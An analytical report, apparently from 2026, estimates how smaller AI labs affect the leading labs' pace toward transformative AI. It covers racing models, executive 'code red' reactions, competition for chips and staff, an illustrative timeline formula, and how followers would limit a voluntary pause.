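| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 8.0 |

In Gan's model, adding a fourth lab shortens the 18-month period for three labs by 3.4 months. A fifth makes no further difference, because the labs are already putting everything they can into capability. The 18 months is an input to the model. Gan took it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three labs would race at that speed.

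The fourth lab in this model has as much compute as each of the others, brings its own chips and arrives at the same time, so it isn't a second-tier lab. By Gan's formula for dividing the prize, a lab that arrived a year after three tied leaders would have a 12 per cent chance of winning, compared with 25 per cent for an equal fourth lab. Adding the late lab would change each leader's gain from arriving a month earlier by less than 1 per cent.

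Even the effect of an equal fourth lab depends on an assumption about risk. In Gan's main version, the total risk at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, so each lab causes a smaller part of it and worries less. Gan also gives a version in which every lab adds its own risk. Under that version's formula, shown in the last column of the table, the fourth lab slightly slows each of the others. The 3.4 months is therefore weak evidence about how another start-up would affect the leaders' speed.

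Gan also finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would slow down to the pace of a common rule, which stretches the period to 69 months. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the risk that its research added. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish a lot, but the leaders don't, so this result doesn't apply to today's labs. A challenger that publishes when the leaders don't gives them its methods without changing their reasons to hurry.

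### Challengers and a voluntary slowdown

Challengers could matter more if the leaders tried to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked whether two firms could slow down without government intervention. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and both firms are in danger whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that research.

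Both firms always race when the danger is low and restrain themselves when it is high, and in between either outcome is possible. Under restraint, the follower still goes at full speed, while the leader stops at some distance beyond what safety research can handle and waits until either safety research or the follower catches up. If its nearest rival worked at the leader's former speed, the leader could pause for about as long as the rival was behind, whether two months or eleven. A strong second tier would thus limit how long the leaders could wait, even if it had little effect on them while they were racing.

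Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a firm can hide its progress, the more it gains by breaking the truce, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. Safe Superintelligence, which releases nothing, would be especially hard for the others to trust.

A public promise by one lab may also have only a limited effect. In Gan's model, if one of three labs nearly stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful and expect rivals to slow down too if one firm can make its commitment credible, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In both models, rivals slow down somewhat, but neither shows that a small challenger with little to lose would do the same.

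### A race between human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired online participants, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, players chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize. Winners could lose everything in a setback, and the chance of this grew with the share of rounds they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

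The experiment did not support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60 per cent as when it was 90 per cent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants and found that people tended to copy their rivals. For players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 80 to 90 per cent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

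The finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Every participant had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't show what happens when another competitor joins. It suggests that AI labs may respond to what their rivals have just done as well as to how far behind they are.

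### How the leaders have reacted

Executives often say that a rival made them move faster. To check this, an outsider needs to know which rival worried the company, what the company changed, and whether it had already planned the change.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. About a week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it impressive, described having a new competitor as "legit invigorating" and promised that "we will pull up some releases", according to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype*. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, but R1 can have advanced that release by a few days at most. OpenAI had said in December that o3-mini might come out at the end of January, according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?*, and on 17 January Altman said it was about two weeks away.

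OpenAI may have brought other releases forward, but outsiders can't tell without its earlier schedule. Altman later said that DeepSeek had prompted a "code red", an internal alert for staff to concentrate on one goal, according to Fortune (2025). He also conceded that OpenAI had been too closed about its technology (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). The company released open-weight models later that year, which gave more people access to existing capabilities but did little to advance the frontier.

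Altman declared OpenAI's next well-known code red on 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on autonomous agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reported that the alert would last eight weeks.

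OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the code red memo. But according to *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025), customers had already been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have largely finished it before the memo. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for it.

The alert may have done more for later models. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said it was largely about pushing "the rate at which we see improvement" in certain areas, according to Fortune (2025). Moving staff from advertising to models would speed up frontier progress, but moving them from agents to a better chatbot might slow the work that matters most for transformative AI, since agents would carry out long research projects.

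In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, described code reds as a way to focus on one topic. Focusing on one project leaves less time for others, so the total amount of research may barely change. Releasing a finished model early also has a limited effect, because the public gets that model sooner but the next one doesn't necessarily arrive any earlier.

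Google declared a code red after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 (Goldman, 2025). It merged its two main AI labs in 2023, and its co-founder Sergey Brin returned to work full-time. This is probably the clearest case of a smaller company making a larger one move faster, though OpenAI was ahead of Google at the time.

| Company that reacted | Rival | Rival's position | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|
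| Google, from late 2022 | OpenAI | ahead | merged its AI labs |
| OpenAI, January 2025 | DeepSeek | about four months behind | code red, promise of earlier releases |
| OpenAI, date unpublished | Anthropic | frontier lab | code red |
| OpenAI, December 2025 | Google | ahead on several tests | more staff on ChatGPT, agents and advertising delayed |

DeepSeek is the only second-tier lab in the table, and it had no large funding round. It worried OpenAI because its model was good and cheap. No comparable reaction to Inflection, Safe Superintelligence or Reflection has become public, and Microsoft's internal documents seldom mentioned Inflection. Companies keep most internal memos private, so outsiders may have missed smaller reactions.

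The leaders would have had strong reasons to hurry even without DeepSeek. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, cited by Kahn and colleagues, estimates that Anthropic had 40 per cent of the market for business customers by late 2025, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the figures. If they are even roughly right, OpenAI had two strong first-tier rivals in its most valuable market.

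Altman's comments suggest that distant rivals matter more than patent-race models imply. He compares new competitors to a pandemic, where early action has the most effect, and has said, "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen." He expected one or two code reds a year "for a long time". If OpenAI works this way, a challenger can provoke a response well before it catches up, though it still has to release something that OpenAI considers a threat.

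Rivals can also affect how cautious the leaders are. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. A second-tier lab that is months behind could trigger this by openly releasing a capability that the leaders already had but were restricting. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House on safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. The signatories include two large second-tier labs, Meta and xAI, but none of the start-ups or Chinese labs.

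### Chips

Challengers could slow the leaders by taking chips the leaders need. The effect depends on who would otherwise have used those chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. If new chips take three months to install, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running, and the five developers had about 6.2 million of them, or 38 per cent. If installation takes six months, the world total falls to 12 million and their share rises to about half.

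Everyone else used the rest, including companies that recommend videos and advertisements, generate images or run other labs' open-weight models. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in late 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to another estimate by Epoch AI. They rent much of it out, so the chips a start-up leases from one of them might otherwise have gone to a bank or a video site rather than a frontier lab.

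Assuming that a single leader would otherwise have received all of a challenger's chips gives an upper limit on how much the challenger slows that leader by taking them. Reflection's leased chips, roughly 46,000 H100-equivalents, would have made OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 only 2.6 per cent larger, which is a week's growth for a fleet that quadruples each year.

The gigawatt that Thinking Machines has ordered would be a bigger loss to OpenAI. If OpenAI has ten gigawatts when those chips are running, one more would make its fleet 10 per cent larger. OpenAI would need about five weeks to add that much if its power grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, the rate Epoch AI gives as an example for 2026 and 2027. This again assumes that OpenAI would have got every chip.

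Among second-tier labs, Meta's and SpaceXAI's took by far the most chips, and together had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Those chips would have made the three leaders' combined fleet 36 per cent larger, equivalent to nearly three more months of growth at OpenAI's rate. The leaders' loss was smaller than that, because Meta would probably have kept many of its chips for advertising even without a frontier lab.

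Chip rental prices suggest that the leaders limit the challengers' access to chips more than the challengers limit theirs. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely causes. After such a rise, a lab with a fixed budget can rent about 23 per cent fewer chips. This hurts a start-up that relies on investors' money more than it hurts Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

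A challenger can also increase the computing power available to leaders. xAI built Colossus 1, its first large data centre in Memphis, to train its own models. In 2026 it agreed to rent the entire site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what it reportedly spent on all its cloud computing in 2025. Colossus 1 alone equals a quarter of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025.

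Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 makes it harder to claim that xAI slowed Anthropic down by buying chips. While xAI was using Colossus 1, its chips weren't available to others. But xAI had also found a site, secured electricity and put up the buildings very quickly, and without xAI some of that capacity might not have existed in 2026. The deal immediately gave Anthropic a working data centre that it didn't have to build. Anthropic may have paid well above the market price, and SpaceXAI can spend that money on Colossus 2, which may help it compete later.

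New orders from challengers can encourage chip makers and cloud companies to expand, but the start-ups are too small to make much difference. Reflection's two contracts cost about $2.1 billion a year, while the whole industry's investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

Competition for chips will probably matter more in future. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI could still expand by outbidding other users. In an example from Epoch AI, the two labs together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their fleets every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. By then, most chips that a challenger bought would be ones that Anthropic or OpenAI wanted.

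### Staff and money

Chip factories can expand within a few years, but the supply of experienced AI researchers is harder to increase, so losing staff could hurt a leader more than losing chips. Goldman reported that dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left, some for Thinking Machines and Meta. Meta offered researchers enormous pay packages, and Mark Zuckerberg courted some of them in person. Former OpenAI and Google staff also founded several of the new start-ups.

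FutureSearch's forecasts suggest that six start-ups will hire few senior people from the three largest labs, compared with those labs' total staff. The median forecasts for how many each will have hired by August 2027 are 14 for Reflection, 12 for Discovery Loop, 7 for Ineffable, 6 for Thinking Machines, 3 for Safe Superintelligence and 2 for AMI Labs. These add up to 44 people, though the ranges are wide. OpenAI alone had 3,200 employees in December 2025.

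Counting departures can understate a lab's loss, because a few people may be responsible for much of its progress. But the people who leave keep working elsewhere. Reflection has about 200 H100-equivalents per employee, if its SpaceXAI lease covers 46,000. OpenAI had about 540 per employee at the end of 2025, or 280 counting only research compute. Many of OpenAI's employees aren't researchers, so each researcher there probably has access to much more than 280. Someone who moves to Reflection can still run serious experiments, but can't test the results at OpenAI's scale.

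Whether a departure slows the frontier also depends on what the person would have done if they had stayed. Google DeepMind might have given David Silver little compute for AI that learns without human data. If so, his departure set Gemini back less than his reputation suggests, and it allows a test of a different approach. The loss to the frontier is clearer when an expert in training large language models leaves to train a weaker one elsewhere.

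Some departures are temporary. Noam Shazeer was away from Google for about three years. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two co-founders of Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in January 2026, less than a year after the start-up launched. When people return, the leading lab loses only the work they would have done while away, and it gains whatever they learned. It may have to pay a great deal to get them back, as Google did for Shazeer.

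Money is the input that challengers are least likely to take from the leaders. Together, the six start-ups have raised much less than Anthropic did in a single round in May 2026. If investors in Reflection or Safe Superintelligence had instead given Anthropic another few billion dollars, it could hardly have moved faster, at least while chips were scarce.

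## Estimating the effect on timelines to transformative AI

Converting the effects of shared ideas, rivalry and competition for chips and staff into months makes them comparable. The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast. Most of its inputs are guesses, and it is mainly useful for showing which of them affect the result most.

### An illustrative calculation

Research speeds up less than in proportion to the resources that go into it. In the growth models of the economist Charles Jones, the rate of discovery is:

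new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below one because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes discovery only 1.41 times as fast. The exponent φ describes how much earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. It doesn't affect the comparison here, because the labs have to make the same discoveries with or without the challengers.

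No one has measured λ well for AI. Gan assumes 0.5 for compute, so a lab needs four times the research compute to double its pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also uses 0.5, but for research labour and for a different reason. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so extra people achieve less without extra chips. By that reasoning, a challenger that added people and chips in proportion would have an exponent closer to 1, before allowing for duplicated work.

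The effect of challengers on the leaders' pace can then be written as:

pace = (1 + r) × [1 + f(s − a)]^λ

months saved = T × (1 − 1/pace)

- f is the challengers' research input as a fraction of the leaders'.
- s is the share of it that benefits the leaders, through papers, open models or staff.
- a is the share of the challengers' resources that the leaders would otherwise have had.
- r is how much faster rivalry makes the leaders.
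- T is the number of months that would remain without the challengers.

Suppose that 36 months remain, the exponent is 0.5, and challengers add 5 per cent to the leaders' input without taking anything from them. If the leaders benefit from all of this added input, their pace rises by 2.5 per cent and transformative AI arrives just under a month sooner. If they benefit from 30 per cent of it, transformative AI arrives about eight days sooner. If the challengers share nothing, but competition from them makes the leaders 5 per cent faster, it arrives about 1.7 months sooner.

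| Case (36 months remaining) | Effect on arrival |
|---|---|
| All shared | 26 days sooner |
| 30% shared | 8 days sooner |
| 30% shared, exponent 0.25 | 4 days sooner |
| 30% shared, exponent 1 | 16 days sooner |
| 30% shared, challengers three times as large | 24 days sooner |
| 30% shared, leaders would have had half the resources | 6 days later |
| Nothing shared, leaders would have had all the resources | 28 days later |
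| Nothing shared, rivalry makes leaders 1% faster | 11 days sooner |
| Nothing shared, rivalry makes leaders 5% faster | 52 days sooner |

For small challengers, the estimate depends mainly on rivalry. Rivalry affects everything the leaders do, whereas sharing adds at most 5 per cent to their input, and the exponent halves the effect of that addition. A rivalry effect of only 1 per cent is larger than the effect of 30 per cent sharing.

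Rivalry is also the input with the least evidence behind it. With an exponent of 0.5, a leader needs about 10 per cent more research input to go 5 per cent faster. OpenAI, which spent about half its compute budget on research in 2025, could do this by moving a twentieth of its total compute from serving customers to research. A rival with a strong model might provoke that shift, but a start-up that is nearly a year behind probably wouldn't. For most start-ups, r is therefore likely to be well below 5 per cent.

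Five per cent is also a high estimate of a start-up's research input. The three leaders had about 4.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Reflection's lease covers perhaps 46,000, or 1 per cent of that total. If 30 per cent of Reflection's work reached the leaders, transformative AI would arrive less than two days sooner.

For the large second-tier labs, however, even the direction of the effect depends on who would otherwise have used their chips. Meta's and SpaceXAI's chips together came to 36 per cent of the leaders' total. If 30 per cent of their work reached the leaders, transformative AI would arrive 1.8 months sooner. But if the leaders would otherwise have had half of those chips, it would arrive 1.4 months later.

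### Why the sharing figures are probably too high

Shared ideas improve the leaders' methods but don't give them more chips for training. Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace of progress on their own. This implies that methods normally account for half to two thirds of progress, and chips for the rest. Sharing all of the challengers' work would then save 13 to 18 days instead of 26.

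The calculation also assumes that the leaders would otherwise work at a constant pace, but their resources are growing quickly. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year at an exponent of 0.5. After 36 months the labs do eight times as much research each month as at the start, so they can quickly make up for a small loss of input. On those assumptions, and before the correction for methods, full sharing saves 11 days and a 5 per cent rivalry effect saves 22 days.

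In Gan's example, halving the share of compute that goes to capability research delays arrival only from 18 months to 22.1. The formula doesn't depend on how much AI speeds up research, as long as the 18-month estimate already accounts for that speedup.

### What happened when Inflection and Adept broke up

If Inflection and Adept had affected the frontier much, its pace might have changed after they lost their founders in 2024. Epoch AI tested for changes of pace by fitting two connected straight lines to the record scores on its capability index from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the pace changed on 8 April 2024, three weeks after Microsoft announced that it had hired Inflection's founders and more than a month before Adept's founders left for Amazon. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

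The date of the speed-up is too uncertain to conclude that the two start-ups had been holding the leaders back. Only 17 models set a record in those four years. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which covers nearly all of Inflection's time as a contender. The interval for the size of the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Epoch AI also didn't compare its two lines with smooth exponential growth, which would have no break. A different measure, based on the length of task that models can complete, shows a smaller acceleration of 40 per cent in October 2024.

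The change is also far too large for Inflection to have caused. Inflection's 5,000 H100s were about 5 per cent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023. By the formula above, adding or removing that much input would change OpenAI's pace by 2 or 3 per cent, less than a thirtieth of the acceleration that Epoch AI found. An effect that small, in either direction, could not be detected in 17 data points.

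The timing doesn't suggest a causal link either. Leading labs must have done much of the work on their spring 2024 models before Inflection broke up. The founders' new employers, Microsoft and Amazon, weren't setting records. Other challengers, including xAI and DeepSeek, were growing stronger, so the leaders didn't face less competition overall.

The scores themselves provide better explanations. GPT-4 set a very high record in March 2023, and the best score was only about 1.5 points higher by April 2024, which makes the earlier trend look slow. The record then rose 5.9 points between OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini, in September 2024, and o1, in December. At the old rate, that rise would have taken more than eight months. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with these models and with the leading labs' growing use of reinforcement learning.

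The historical record shows that frontier progress didn't depend on Inflection and Adept, since the leading labs continued at least as fast without them. We can't tell from this record whether the two labs slightly sped up or slowed down that progress.

### If the leaders slow down

Second-tier labs matter most if the leaders deliberately stop or slow down. The frontier then stands still only until a follower reaches it. For a complete pause by the leaders, the delay to the frontier is:

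delay = P − max(0, vP − L)

P is the length of the pause in months. L is how far behind the best follower is, measured in months of progress at the leaders' former pace, and v is the follower's pace as a fraction of that pace. For a 12-month pause, the formula gives:

| Follower's pace, compared with the leaders' former pace | Delay if the follower is 2 months behind | Delay if it is 11 months behind |
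|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 months | 11 months |
| Half | 8 months | 12 months |
| A quarter | 11 months | 12 months |

If the leaders paused for a year and a follower two months behind kept up their old pace, the follower would catch up in two months and advance the frontier for the other ten. The frontier would end up two months behind where it would have been. The delay would be the same if the leaders halved their pace instead of stopping, although the follower would then take four months to catch up.

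In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for safety work. On Raschka's measure, Moonshot was about three months behind in early December. If it could continue at the leaders' pace, a pause by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alone would gain about three months, much less than supporters of a slowdown want.

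Amodei's plan reflects this problem. Its first step, which Anthropic has committed to on its own, is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which doesn't require anyone to slow down. The second step would limit the rate of progress through coordination between companies in democratic countries, and the third would try to bring in authoritarian governments. Amodei expects some of the coordination between companies to need government support because of legal obstacles.

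### Would the followers slow down too?

Followers might not keep up their pace without the leaders. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. The essay *America First* reaches a similar conclusion about open-weight labs outside the United States. It relies on a rough estimate by the independent researcher Gavin Leech of the causes of those labs' success, and acknowledges that Leech may not be confident in it.

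The argument is plausible, but the effect would probably take time to appear. A follower can keep learning from the leaders' existing models until it matches them. After that, it has to find every improvement itself. Suppose the leaders pause for a year, and a follower two months behind catches up at full speed and then drops to half speed. In the remaining ten months it advances the frontier by five months' progress, so the pause delays the frontier by seven months. This is much better than the two-month delay if the follower had stayed at full speed, though still short of a year.

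What the leaders stop doing also matters. *America First* points out that releasing new capabilities more slowly need not slow internal progress much. If the leaders kept their new models private but continued their research, followers would have less to copy and the real frontier would keep moving. To outsiders, the followers would seem to be catching up while falling further behind.

The surest way to make a slowdown last is to apply the same rule to the followers. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. IFP recommends using the existing US-China dialogue to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance.

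A purely American rule would cover Meta, SpaceXAI and Reflection but miss Moonshot, which is closer to the frontier than Reflection. An international rule could also miss Moonshot if it applied only above a fixed amount of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is less than half the European threshold and about 4% of the Californian one. Yet the model was only seven months behind the leading models on Epoch AI's index. A rule meant to hold back the frontier would have to be based on capability as well as compute.

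Even a rule that bound every lab would have to be strict, because compute keeps growing while the labs limit capability research. In Gan's model, the best common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months cuts capability research from 50 per cent of compute to 7.7 per cent.

### How forecasters treat the second tier

Timeline forecasts mostly focus on the leading AI company. The AI Futures Project's model includes a milestone called Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No other company can reach this milestone first unless it becomes the leader, so a follower affects the forecast only by changing the leader's pace.

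The project's November 2026 update depends even more on a single lab. Its main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

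Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of that by November at less than 4 per cent. They now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

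Progress may have accelerated less across the industry than at Anthropic. When METR included models from all developers, it found progress 1.4 times as fast as before. METR suggests the difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. If AI also accounts for 80 per cent of this smaller acceleration, it has made progress about 1.3 times as fast, well below the figure in the forecast. But Amodei writes that AI has begun to speed up its own development across the industry, so Anthropic is probably not a complete exception.

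Leaving out the followers makes little difference to these forecasts while the leaders are racing. The update's different methods give dates more than a year apart, from February 2027 to mid-2028, so adding a few days for Reflection's published methods would be pointless. Shorter timelines also reduce the followers' effect. With 12 months remaining instead of 36, sharing 30 per cent of the challengers' work saves less than three days, and a 5 per cent rivalry effect saves 17 days.

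The omission is more serious in a forecast that includes a slowdown. A forecaster who delays the date by a year because the leaders agree to pause has to consider what Moonshot and DeepSeek would do in that year. The question doesn't arise in the November forecasts, which assume no substantial slowdown. FutureSearch's prediction that a leading lab will build superhuman AI first also assumes that the race continues.

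### What automated research would do to the gap

Automated research could quickly widen the gap between leaders and followers. Suppose a challenger is three months behind when the leader doubles its pace, and the challenger's pace stays the same. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old pace and the challenger has made one. The challenger is then 15 months of old-pace work behind. A conventional measure of lag would show only 7.5 months, because that is how long ago the leader passed the challenger's current level.

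The gap grows much less if the challenger gets the same benefit from AI three months later. The challenger stays three months behind, but each month now brings twice as much progress, so the gap doubles to six months of work at the old pace.

How soon challengers get the benefit depends partly on whether they can use equally good models. Anyone can rent the leaders' public models, but Anthropic's staff have access to unreleased ones, which they say let them do about 12 times as much work. Staff may well overestimate this, as Lifland and colleagues warn. Cotra reaches a similar figure of about 10 by working back from METR's result. She reasons that if the overall pace of progress has doubled, methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Researchers would then need to work four to nine times as fast, because chips limit how many ideas they can test, and somewhat faster still as the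 easier discoveries run out.

According to Cotra, Anthropic couldn't have achieved this by hiring, because ten people don't get ten times as much done in an hour as one person. Even a large funding round wouldn't solve this problem for a challenger without comparable AI.

The leaders would also benefit from having more chips, which automated researchers need both to run and to test ideas. Forecasts cited by Epoch AI put Anthropic and OpenAI at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. FutureSearch's central forecast for Reflection is 0.12 gigawatts two years later, less than a fortieth as much.

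The leaders are also becoming more careful about what they reveal. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy anyway, but the redactions suggest that Anthropic believes it knows things its rivals could use. If leaders share less and do more of the research themselves, challengers will find it harder to keep up and to contribute anything the leaders lack.

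A wider gap would give the leaders more time to slow down. In the example where only the leader speeds up, it could pause after a year for 15 months before the challenger caught up, compared with three months at the start. But Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that replaces human researchers, and perhaps the model itself. Such a theft would remove most of the leaders' extra time at once, and a follower with enough chips could then continue from where the leaders had stopped.
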